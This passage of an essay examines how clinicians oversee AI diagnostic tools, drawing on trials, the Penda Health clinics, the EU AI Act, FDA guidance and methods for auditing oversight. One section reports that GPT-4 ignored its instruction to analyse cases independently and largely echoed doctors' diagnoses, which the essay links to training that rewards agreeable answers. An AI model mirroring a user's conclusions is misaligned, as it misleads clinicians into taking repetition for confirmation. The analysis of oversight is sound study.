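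The researchers wrote instructions that turned GPT-4 into a system for comparing diagnoses. The 27 doctors in the AI-first group pasted in the case, read the model's analysis and then wrote their answers. The 43 in the AI-second group answered using ordinary references such as PubMed, pasted in the case and their answers, and then had to decide whether to revise them. In both groups the system could produce a table showing where doctor and model agreed, where they differed, and what counted for and against each diagnosis. The doctors could then ask the model questions about it.

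Doctors scored 75 per cent with conventional resources, 82 per cent when the AI's opinion came second and 85 per cent when it came first. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, which wasn't significantly better than either group that used it. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6).

The 75 per cent comes from the first answers of the AI-second group, because no separate group worked without AI. Those doctors therefore attempted each case twice, and some of their improvement may have come from thinking again. No group used an ordinary chatbot either. The researchers credit their design for the gain, since GPT-4 had barely helped doctors on the same cases in the trial by Goh and colleagues. But about a third of the doctors in that trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8 per cent in this one, and this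 time a facilitator showed everyone how to paste in the whole case. An ordinary chatbot might have helped these doctors nearly as much.

The order did matter for "clinically actionable decisions", meaning the final diagnosis and the next steps. The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

Everett and colleagues suspect that the model persuaded doctors more when they saw its answer before forming their own. The commit-first design is meant to prevent this anchoring, but here anchoring would have helped, because the model was usually better than the doctors. The researchers hadn't planted any errors in the model's advice, so the trial shows what doctors gain by leaning towards a good system but provides little evidence about what they lose when the system is badly wrong.

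The model also anchored on the doctors' answers. The researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering those answers, but it didn't reliably do so. They checked 29 cases from each group, drawn from two of the six written cases. When the model was given the doctor's three diagnoses, its own list included all three in 14 of the 29 cases. Without them, its list included all three of another doctor's diagnoses for the same case only once. The next steps also overlapped more when the model was given the doctor's answers, matching completely in 15 cases compared with seven.

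This could also explain the worse decisions in the AI-second group. If a doctor has missed a diagnosis, a model that starts with the doctor's list is less likely to suggest it. The doctor may also take the similarity between the two lists as confirmation, although the model has mostly repeated what it was given. A developer can avoid this by having the model analyse the case in a separate session and adding the doctor's answers only afterwards. The trial doesn't show how well the commit-first design would work with this change.

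The AI-second group took about a minute longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap was 92 seconds, which would add half an hour to a clinic with 20 patients.

This evidence dates from December 2024 and January 2025 and concerns GPT-4. Newer models beat doctors by more, which strengthens the case for showing the advice first in routine work. But the doctors worked from written cases and didn't have to examine anyone. On a ward, early advice might lead a doctor to stop asking questions, and the missing answers would never reach the model.

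### Criticising the doctor's plan

Software can look for problems in a plan the doctor has written, instead of supplying the ready-made conclusions that Sokol and colleagues object to. In 1983 Perry Miller described ATTENDING, a program that commented on an anaesthetist's plan, and Langlotz and Shortliffe adapted a consultation system to do the same with its users' plans.

The software might display the objection that the doctor plans to send the 68-year-old home without a cardiac blood test. The doctor can answer the objection or order the test. This targets premature closure, and if the plan is sound, answering takes less time than reading a full alternative diagnosis. In *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma favour "pointed questions" for similar reasons. A question such as "What makes a heart problem unlikely here?" requires the doctor to think, though it also gives a fairly strong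 hint.

Critique is limited because it starts from the doctor's view of the case. If the plan assumes a stomach problem, the software may suggest a better stomach drug and never mention the heart. The overlap in Everett's trial suggests this danger is real, and training may make it worse by rewarding models for answers people like, which tend to be agreeable. The software should therefore diagnose the patient before it reads the plan. It should still disclose its diagnosis if the doctor asks.

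Doctors can criticise the software too. One participant in the trial noticed that the model had called a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C) a fever, and the model accepted the correction. But in 10 per cent of AI-second cases, the model left out the table comparing its analysis with the doctor's, which was the main point of the design.

### Requiring a reason

A hospital can ask doctors to type a sentence explaining why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice. Starke and colleagues list such requests among the "Socratic" features that could help doctors resist overconfidence.

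The best evidence that written reasons change behaviour comes from a trial that didn't involve AI. In 2016, Meeker and colleagues reported on 47 American primary care practices. In some, doctors who prescribed an antibiotic for a respiratory infection that didn't call for one had to type a justification, which appeared in the patient's record. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23 to 5 per cent in those practices, and from 24 to 13 per cent in practices without any of the trial's interventions.

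Doctors already knew that antibiotics don't cure colds, so having to write down a bad reason was embarrassing. The same pressure could do harm if a doctor has a good reason that is hard to put into words, or if the system is often wrong. Demanding reasons only from doctors who reject the advice would also make it quicker to agree.

Asking for reasons in both cases is fairer but slower. At 30 seconds each, reasons for 40 decisions would take 20 minutes to write. The hospital could instead ask about a random tenth of decisions, without telling the doctor in advance which ones. It would also have to read the answers, because doctors who find that nobody reads them will soon type "clinical judgement" every time, or have a language model write something longer. "Pain follows meals" is a useful answer because the hospital can check whether such patients turn out to have heart problems, and add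 a question about meals to the record if it matters.

### Showing how far to trust the advice

A doctor who can't check everything needs to know which advice to check. The skin study in *Nature Medicine* showed users the model's confidence figure, but when a model's advice is wrong, its confidence figure may be wrong too. Qazi and colleagues used other models as a check in a June 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

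Seventy-two doctors with training in AI received six written cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the team's 2025 trial, three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Doctors in the treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it is fallible. They also saw a rating and a coloured light for each recommendation, based on the average confidence of three language models from different families.

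According to the trial's registration, a red light meant that average confidence in the recommendation was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy. Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100 per cent, and green meant that all three models were completely confident. Even a green light came with a standard warning about AI errors.

Doctors with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than doctors who saw the recommendations alone (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is a useful gain for a design that takes seconds to read, though it may have been quite small given the interval.

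That figure combines the signals' effect when the advice was wrong with their effect when it was correct, and a hospital needs to know the two separately. The signals might have raised scores by 15 points on the three faulty cases and left the others unchanged. Or they might have raised scores by 25 points on the faulty cases and lowered them by 10 on the rest, because doctors became suspicious of good advice too. Either pattern would produce an average gain of about 7.5 points. But if only one recommendation in ten were faulty, as in a fairly good real system, the first would raise the average score by 1.5 points and the second would lower it by 6.5.

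The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for other models to detect, because a person wrote them and they may not resemble the mistakes that language models make. If ChatGPT misdiagnoses a patient because it learned from misleading literature, the other models may have learned from the same literature and fail to catch the mistake. The next trial should use errors that the model made on its own.

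Leo Anthony Celi's team at MIT has proposed a system that calculates an "Epistemic Virtue Score" to test whether the model's confidence exceeds the evidence (Shryock, 2026, *AI's new prescription*). If it does, the software pauses and recommends a particular test or a specialist. This is more useful than an uncertainty estimate alone, which leaves the doctor to work out what would resolve the uncertainty. The team has begun introducing the system to clinicians in a Boston-area hospital network, so there is not yet any evidence of how it affects their decisions.

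A confidence signal cannot show how much a patient fears another bleed. For such cases, Starke and colleagues propose a "scope boundary", a notice that the decision also depends on something only the patient can supply. They also warn against too much caution, since displaying doubt about a nearly certain diagnosis misleads the doctor too.

### Warning only about probable errors

Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in Nairobi, has tested the selective approach with real patients. Most of Penda's patients are seen by clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a year's internship, without a doctor. An early version of its software, AI Consult, gave feedback only when the clinical officers clicked a button, and they used it in about 60 per cent of visits. The next version runs in the background.

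*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses GPT-4o to review what the clinician has written so far each time they finish a section of the record, such as the history or the diagnosis. A green tick means GPT-4o found no concerns. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert covers the record until the clinician acknowledges it. They can then change the decision or carry on.

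Penda had to adjust what counted as red. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, remained a reason for an alert, but Penda relaxed the rule on incomplete histories because it triggered so many alerts. Timing was also a problem in early tests, because the advice arrived when patients were about to leave for the pharmacy and clinicians found it awkward to take back what they had just told them.

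The first study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. Outside doctors then rated a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a larger test of whether patients benefited, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate slightly favoured the AI,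 but the difference could have been due to chance. The trial ruled out a large benefit, though a modest one remains possible.

Independent doctors again thought that clinicians with the tool recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans. This may overstate the improvement in care, because the clinicians could copy the software's suggestions into their notes. Some patients clearly benefited, though. In Michigan Public (2026), Njeri, a clinical officer, credits AI Consult with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

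Automation bias doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and considered the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92 per cent. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The experts thought the clinicians' response was justified in just 28 per cent. Making these clinicians commit to a judgement before seeing the advice, or reminding them that AI is fallible, would probably have been the wrong remedy.

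In the earlier study, Penda had dealt with this by tracking how often each clinician finished a visit with a red alert unresolved, coaching clinicians, and showing each one how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell from between 35 and 40 per cent to 20 per cent in the AI group. It stayed at about 40 per cent in the other group, where the software recorded alerts but did not display them. The share of visits in which the first check came back red also fell in the AI group, from 45 to 35 per cent, which suggests that clinicians were learning from the warnings to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared.

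But a clinician who correctly rejects an alert gets a worse ranking, as happened at the insurer that measured agreement with its algorithm. One clinician complained that the software flagged injections even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down. The pressure was more defensible at Penda because most alerts were sound. It would be better still to exclude alerts that reviewers consider mistaken from the ranking.

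Selective warnings also leave doctors unprotected when the software misses an error. In the first study, the outside doctors found a diagnostic error in about 20 per cent of the visits where the final check of the diagnosis was green. They often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the true figure is uncertain, but a green tick clearly didn't mean the diagnosis was right. Penda had added the tick because clinicians kept waiting to see whether an alert would appear. A plain message that the check had finished would have solved that problem without looking like approval.

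It is unclear whether the tool lengthens visits. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it in the first study, but 11 minutes in both groups in the later trial. The later trial added no incentives to act on the alerts, so clinicians may have spent less time responding to them.

### Sending each case to a person or to the system

As Agarwal and colleagues suggested for most chest X-rays, the last design assigns each case to either the software or a person instead of combining two opinions about every patient. For this to work, the software has to recognise the cases in which a person would do better. Everett and colleagues cite work by Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, who trained a model for detecting breast cancer in lymph nodes to concentrate on the slides that pathologists find hardest and to recognise when to hand a slide over.

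In this invented example, the system is confident about 700 of 1,000 cases and unsure about the rest.

| | Cases | System right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| System is confident | 700 | 686 | 595 |
| System is unsure | 300 | 180 | 225 |
| Total | 1,000 | 866 | 820 |

If the system decides the first group and the doctor decides the second, they get 911 cases right, more than either would alone. The doctor also has more than three times as long for each case.

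This division of cases depends on the system's confidence reflecting its accuracy. If the system and the doctor were each just as accurate on cases where the system was unsure as on cases where it was confident, giving the doctor 300 cases would reduce the number of correct decisions to about 852. The hospital would do better to let the system decide every case. The hospital should therefore send doctors a random sample of the confident cases too, to check that the division still works.

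Routing can keep a professional on every case. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest, where a second opinion was most likely to matter, to two. Ordinary screening would have used two radiologists for every scan, so the number of readings fell by 44 per cent.

Routing preserves the doctor's reasoning better than any other design in the cases sent to the doctor, but removes it entirely from the rest. A doctor who sees only difficult cases may also lose a sense of what an ordinary one looks like. The hospital also has to decide whether to show the doctor the system's uncertain answer. Showing it did more harm than good in the study by Agarwal and colleagues.

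### Protecting doctors' reasoning by restricting it

Hiding an AI's advice from doctors so that they think for themselves looks a lot like epistemic paternalism. The hospital withholds evidence because it expects the doctor to give it the wrong weight, as Goldman's judge does with the jury. The interference is smaller than with a juror, because a doctor who commits to a judgement first sees the advice afterwards and can change their mind. Withholding the advice still meets Jackson's definition if the delay is significant and the doctor hasn't consented.

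Jackson defends choosing a helpful order for information. This defence covers a screen that puts the box for the doctor's own diagnosis above a "show advice" button, which is only a nudge because the doctor can press the button first. It doesn't cover a panel that hides the software's findings until the doctor has typed something. If the doctor asks for the findings before then and the hospital refuses, the hospital is withholding information as well as choosing its order.

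Croce's reply to Bullock, that some interference increases autonomy, is more promising here, because doctors who commit first form their own view and remain free to keep it. The hospital still has to show that the design works. In Everett's trial, the doctors who committed first did no better overall than the others and made worse actionable decisions. A hospital whose software is usually right would therefore struggle to meet Ahlstrom-Vij's burden of proof for a locked panel, unless it had evidence that its doctors were following the software when it made serious errors.

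The other designs raise the problem to different degrees. A truthful confidence signal isn't paternalistic, because it gives the doctor more evidence. But a hospital that turned some green lights orange to keep doctors alert would be deceiving them. Penda's yellow bell mostly avoids the problem with selective warnings because the clinician can open it and read the lesser concerns. A system that discarded those concerns without telling clinicians would be withholding evidence, even if the aim was to prevent alert fatigue.

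Consent can remove the paternalism if doctors know roughly what the hospital is hiding and why, and can refuse without penalty, even if they aren't told about each occasion. Airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to keep security staff alert, and the staff can agree to this without knowing which images are fake. A hospital could test its doctors with faulty recommendations on the same terms, provided it used old cases and never patients awaiting treatment.

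The doctors who refuse may be the ones who most need the protection. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study disliked the designs that helped them most. The hospital could show doctors their own results with and without a rule, then ask them to choose which rule to follow for the next three months. A doctor who finds the locked panel irritating on a busy afternoon would then be keeping to their own decision.

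A doctor can't consent on the patient's behalf, though. The doctor may have agreed to spend ten minutes forming an independent opinion before seeing the warning, but that matters little if the 68-year-old is having a heart attack. Any design that delays advice therefore needs an exception for emergencies. The software should apply it automatically, because a doctor who suspects a stomach problem won't know there is an emergency.

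## What the law requires of human oversight and whether it works

Hospitals mostly choose these designs themselves. Laws on AI tend to require something vaguer, usually that a competent person oversee the system or make the final decision. The European Union's version of this requirement is the most detailed, but it doesn't apply yet.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and some systems that courts and welfare agencies use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the developer, or "provider", must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

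Suppose a hospital makes the doctor treating the 68-year-old the overseer of its cardiac software. The developer must have enabled the doctor to understand what the software can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret the probability correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. The doctor must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and to bring the software to a safe halt, for instance with a stop button. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so how much a busy emergency department needs is debatable.

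Article 14 demands less human involvement than people often assume. It requires that people be *able* to oversee a system, not that they approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A prescribing system with monitoring, audits and a stop button might comply without a doctor deciding each case, although Giorgetti and colleagues think the article prevents decision-support systems from working fully autonomously.

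The overseer can be someone other than the treating doctor. A hospital that makes doctors follow a score unless a senior doctor agrees to depart from it could name the senior doctor as overseer. A rule that let nobody reject the score would be much harder to reconcile with Article 14.

### Who carries the duty

The hospital, which the Act calls a "deployer", has its own duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to pose a risk, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A doctor employed by the hospital has no separate duty under either article.

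Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this division doesn't match the causes of the problem. Only the developer has an explicit duty concerning automation bias, but the hospital controls how many patients each doctor sees and how tired the doctors are. They argue that hospitals must also address the bias as far as they control its causes. This is a plausible reading of Article 26, though the article doesn't mention automation bias.

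They also worry that developers will treat a written warning as enough to meet the duty. A developer could add "Users may over-rely on this system" to the manual and claim to have made doctors aware. Such a warning is unlikely to achieve much, since even the trained doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial did worse when the advice contained errors.

A violation would also be hard to prove, because awareness is a state of mind and a single bad decision isn't proof of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might examine the time stamps on a series of decisions for signs of inattention.

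Article 14 is also one-sided, because it mentions over-reliance on AI but not the habit of rejecting its good advice. More warnings about automation bias could lead clinicians to reject good advice more often in places like the Penda clinics, where this was already a bigger problem than over-reliance.

### Postponement and a possible exemption

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in courts and public services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The Omnibus also weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure "AI literacy" among their staff and now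 have to support its development.

AI medical devices may become exempt from Article 14. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of the EU's medical-device laws. According to the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, this would free AI medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements, although the Commission could later reinstate some of them. The reform isn't law yet, but the European Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the original proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

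The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if a bank's refusal of a loan depends decisively on it, even if a bank employee formally makes the decision. By the same reasoning, a doctor's signature might not be enough to make a hospital's decision a human one. The restriction has exceptions, including for decisions that the person has consented to or that national law authorises with safeguards.

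### The American exemption for advice that a professional can check

American law asks whether a professional can check the software's advice. If so, the software may be exempt from regulation as a medical device. Congress created this exemption in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies it. Exempt software must meet four criteria:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
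- It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA issued the current guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing its 6 January version. The largest change from the 2022 edition concerns software that gives a single recommendation, which the FDA treated as a device in 2022. The FDA still thinks a single specific output fails the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

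Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the 6 January version, describes software that gives a single recommendation as eligible for the exemption itself. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains more precisely that the FDA hasn't changed its interpretation of the statute and has only decided not to enforce it in these cases. That leaves the agency free to withdraw its leniency if it later decides that a product needs regulating (DLA Piper, 2026).

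Covington also notes that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". This is a serious gap, because the doctor and the software may disagree about whether there is only one appropriate option. In Dr Parker's case, guidelines allowed either anticoagulants or monitoring. A system that recommended only the full dose shouldn't qualify, but its developer would be the first to judge whether monitoring was appropriate.

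The FDA has also relaxed its position on risk scores, but not for emergencies. For example, it doesn't intend to regulate software as a device if it predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would if the same software predicted an event within the next 24 hours. The cardiac warning for the 68-year-old would therefore remain a device. Cooley reports that the FDA now considers urgency under the fourth criterion as well as the third. This makes sense because a doctor who has to act within minutes can't independently review much.

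Cooley complains that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with only one article, published in 2004 by an aeronautics institute. The complaint is fair, but much better evidence now supports the concern.

The exemption is weak because it depends on what the developer intends doctors to be able to do, and nobody has to find out whether they do it. A language model can attach references and a fluent rationale to every diagnosis, and a doctor with four minutes per patient may read neither. The software would then have avoided FDA review because of a check that doctors rarely perform.

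### Laws that reserve decisions to professionals

Some American states instead specify by law who must decide. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use software to review whether care is medically necessary. Only a physician or another qualified health professional, not the software, may deny, delay or change care on that ground. They must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

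Under California's SB 1120, insurers can still let software approve care, which is sensible because an approval carries out the treating doctor's decision. But only the insurer's reviewer can refuse care, and the reviewer must consider the treating doctor's view but may reject it. The law probably wouldn't have helped Gene Lokken even if he had lived in California, since federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans.

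Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review medical-necessity denials individually, using independent judgement and without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. The wording is meant to prevent rubber-stamping, but to enforce it, a regulator would need to know how long each review took. Illinois went further in August 2025 by reserving therapy to licensed professionals, who may use AI for administrative and supporting work but can't let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients.

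None of these laws protects a nurse whose employer punishes them for rejecting an alert. An EU directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, shows what such protection could look like. It requires companies such as food-delivery and taxi apps to give the staff who oversee automated decisions the authority to overrule them, and it forbids the companies to dismiss or discipline staff for doing so.

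Oddly, someone who overrules a delivery app has clearer protection than a nurse who overrules a sepsis alert. Article 26 of the AI Act will require overseers to have "authority", which would mean little if a hospital could punish them for using it, but an explicit rule against such punishment would be better. It should protect decisions that were reasonable given what the nurse knew, even if they turn out wrong. The rule at UC Davis offered nurses no such protection.

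### Can people do what these laws ask?

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies require. Even policies that require "meaningful" human input depend on someone recognising when the algorithm is wrong, and research provides little evidence that people can.

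Green also argues that such policies do harm because they let a government defend a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame, and the agency that bought the algorithm and the company that built it are less likely to be held responsible.

The first part of this argument needs qualifying, because the call screeners in Allegheny County, who could look up the records themselves, did notice many faulty scores. Green's conclusion is more convincing for overseers who have only the information the software uses.

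Laux and Ruschemeier give an example of how hard oversight can be even when the overseer has a numerical standard. The developer of a hiring system says that its selection rate for any group should be at least 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men for interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the system has missed its target. But one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer can't tell from 20 applicants whether the system is unfair. That would take records of hundreds of decisions, which the company is much better placed to collect than the overseer.

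Mussie's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes how human oversight can formally remain in place but weaken in practice, as clinicians defer to a system they have reasons to question. The danger is greater in the African hospitals Mussie writes about, because developers often train systems on data that represent local patients poorly.

An oversight duty can also increase the doctor's share of the blame. Giorgetti and colleagues explain that the AI Act doesn't decide who pays compensation, but that giving someone responsibility for a task makes a court more likely to hold them liable if it goes wrong. In the overloaded clinic they imagine, this would protect the institution that caused the problem.

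Green would put the burden on institutions. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. A hospital could meet the same demand without a public vote by showing its regulator how often its doctors catch the system's errors.

Laux and Ruschemeier describe testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible "gold standard". Because of the cost, they doubt that lawmakers will require it for every high-risk system. They propose that the technical standards under the AI Act refer to the current state of research or include a checklist based on it. A checklist is cheaper, but as with a warning in a manual, nobody will know whether it reduces errors unless someone checks.

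### Meaningful human control

*Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) addresses what oversight would need besides a person with a stop button. It uses two conditions that Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018, both of which apply to the whole arrangement of software, staff and rules.

The *tracking* condition requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, including patients, and to change its behaviour when those reasons change. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person in the arrangement to understand what the system can really do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

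Pozzi and Santoni de Sio apply the tracking condition to NarxCare, software that scores American patients for their risk of misusing opioids. A hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis, a painful condition, because she had a high score. It later turned out that her pet's medication had been counted as hers. She had no chance to explain her situation, so her explanation could not affect the decision, even though it would have been a good reason to ignore the score.

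Doctors are formally free to prescribe opioids to a patient with a high score. But the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva, whom Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite, says that those who do so risk legal liability and the loss of their licence. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio compare the result to automation bias. "Outside pressure" is a better description, because a doctor who knows the score is wrong and follows it out of fear isn't over-trusting the software. Training this doctor about AI wouldn't help, so the remedy is different too.

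They also argue that patients may stop volunteering information. Some lose confidence in their ability to contribute after doctors repeatedly dismiss them, while others decide that nobody will listen and answer only what the doctor asks. This is more a plausible prediction than a measured effect, but it would undermine oversight without appearing in any log. A doctor's best reason for rejecting a score is often something the patient has said, such as that the pain follows meals.

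The tracking condition is difficult to apply because somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant. The bail judges responded to many reasons, but some of them predicted little. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio accept that relevance depends on the setting and leave the details to further research. Still, a hospital can run a simple test for tracking by giving doctors two versions of an old case that differ in one important fact, such as whether a prescription was for a pet, and checking whether their decisions differ.

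### What an acceptance rate can show

How often professionals accept the system's output is the easiest thing to measure, and the rate is often very high. In Poland, job-centre clerks could change the category that software assigned to an unemployed person, but the research group AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The reasons included lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors.

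Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. Satariano and Toll Pifarré reported in the *New York Times* in 2024 that officers accepted its rating about 95 per cent of the time. A judicial review of 98 killings found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

These figures are disturbing, but they don't show that officers should have overruled the ratings in those 55 cases. If most women receive low ratings, many of the killings will occur in that group even when the ratings are fairly good. To judge the oversight, we would need to know whether officers had information that pointed to greater danger, and how often they were right when they changed a rating.

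A high acceptance rate would also be expected if the system is usually right, as with a hypothetical system that makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 30 wrong.

| What the overseer does | Acceptance rate | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 30 |
| Rejects 30 decisions at random | 97% | About 58 |
| Rejects exactly the 30 wrong decisions | 97% | 0 |

The last two overseers have the same acceptance rate, but one nearly doubles the number of errors and the other removes them all. An overseer who accepts every decision over thousands of cases is having no effect on them, but an acceptance rate of 97 per cent shows almost nothing until someone checks which decisions the overseer rejected.

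If overseers reject AI advice less often over time, they may be learning or becoming complacent, as with the radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study. A law that set a minimum rejection rate would be a mistake, because overseers could comply by rejecting good advice.

### Testing the oversight itself

A useful audit compares decisions with outcomes, including decisions where doctors accepted the system's advice. If a hospital reviews only the cases where doctors overruled the system, it will find the advice they were wrong to reject but miss the errors they accepted. Reviewers should judge a sample of both accepted and overruled cases without knowing what the software advised, because the advice could bias them in the same way as the doctors.

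The AI Act requires hospitals to keep the system's logs for at least six months, which may be too short to check whether oversight works. A cancer that both the software and the radiologist missed may not be found until the next screening round, a year or more later. The automatic log may also record the system's output but not what the doctor did next, so the hospital should keep a record of both.

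Hospitals can test directly whether doctors notice bad advice by planting errors in the AI's recommendations, provided that they use old cases and the doctors have agreed to such tests. The errors need to be rare, because a training session full of wrong advice will make doctors look more vigilant than they are in ordinary work. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching pictures for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did.

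Planted errors have to be rare, so each doctor sees only a few, and the test measures a department's detection rate more precisely than an individual doctor's. If one doctor catches 12 of 20 planted errors, that doctor's true rate could plausibly be from about 40 to 80 per cent. If 20 doctors catch 240 of 400, the department's rate is probably within about five points of 60 per cent, assuming the doctors are fairly similar.

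Time per case mainly helps expose oversight that can't be genuine. Nobody can consider a patient's history in one second, which is roughly how long Cigna's doctors allegedly spent on each denial. A long review proves much less, because the doctor may have left the screen open during a phone call. Comparing times within a test that includes planted errors is more informative. If doctors spend no longer on the cases with errors than on the others, they probably aren't noticing that anything is wrong.

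The hospital should also check whether doctors can still do the work without the system. Airlines face the same problem with autopilots, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to have pilots fly manually more often. A hospital could schedule sessions in which radiologists read scans before seeing the AI's findings. This would measure their skill and give them practice, and patients would still benefit from the AI because radiologists would see its findings before anyone acted on the result.

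A small clinic can't do all of this alone. The developer could run the planted-error tests across many clinics, and each clinic could check its own logs and workloads. An outside body should see the results, because neither the developer nor the clinic has much reason to publish bad results. If a hospital's doctors catch only one planted error in five, its regulator shouldn't accept their approval as a safeguard, no matter how many of them sign.
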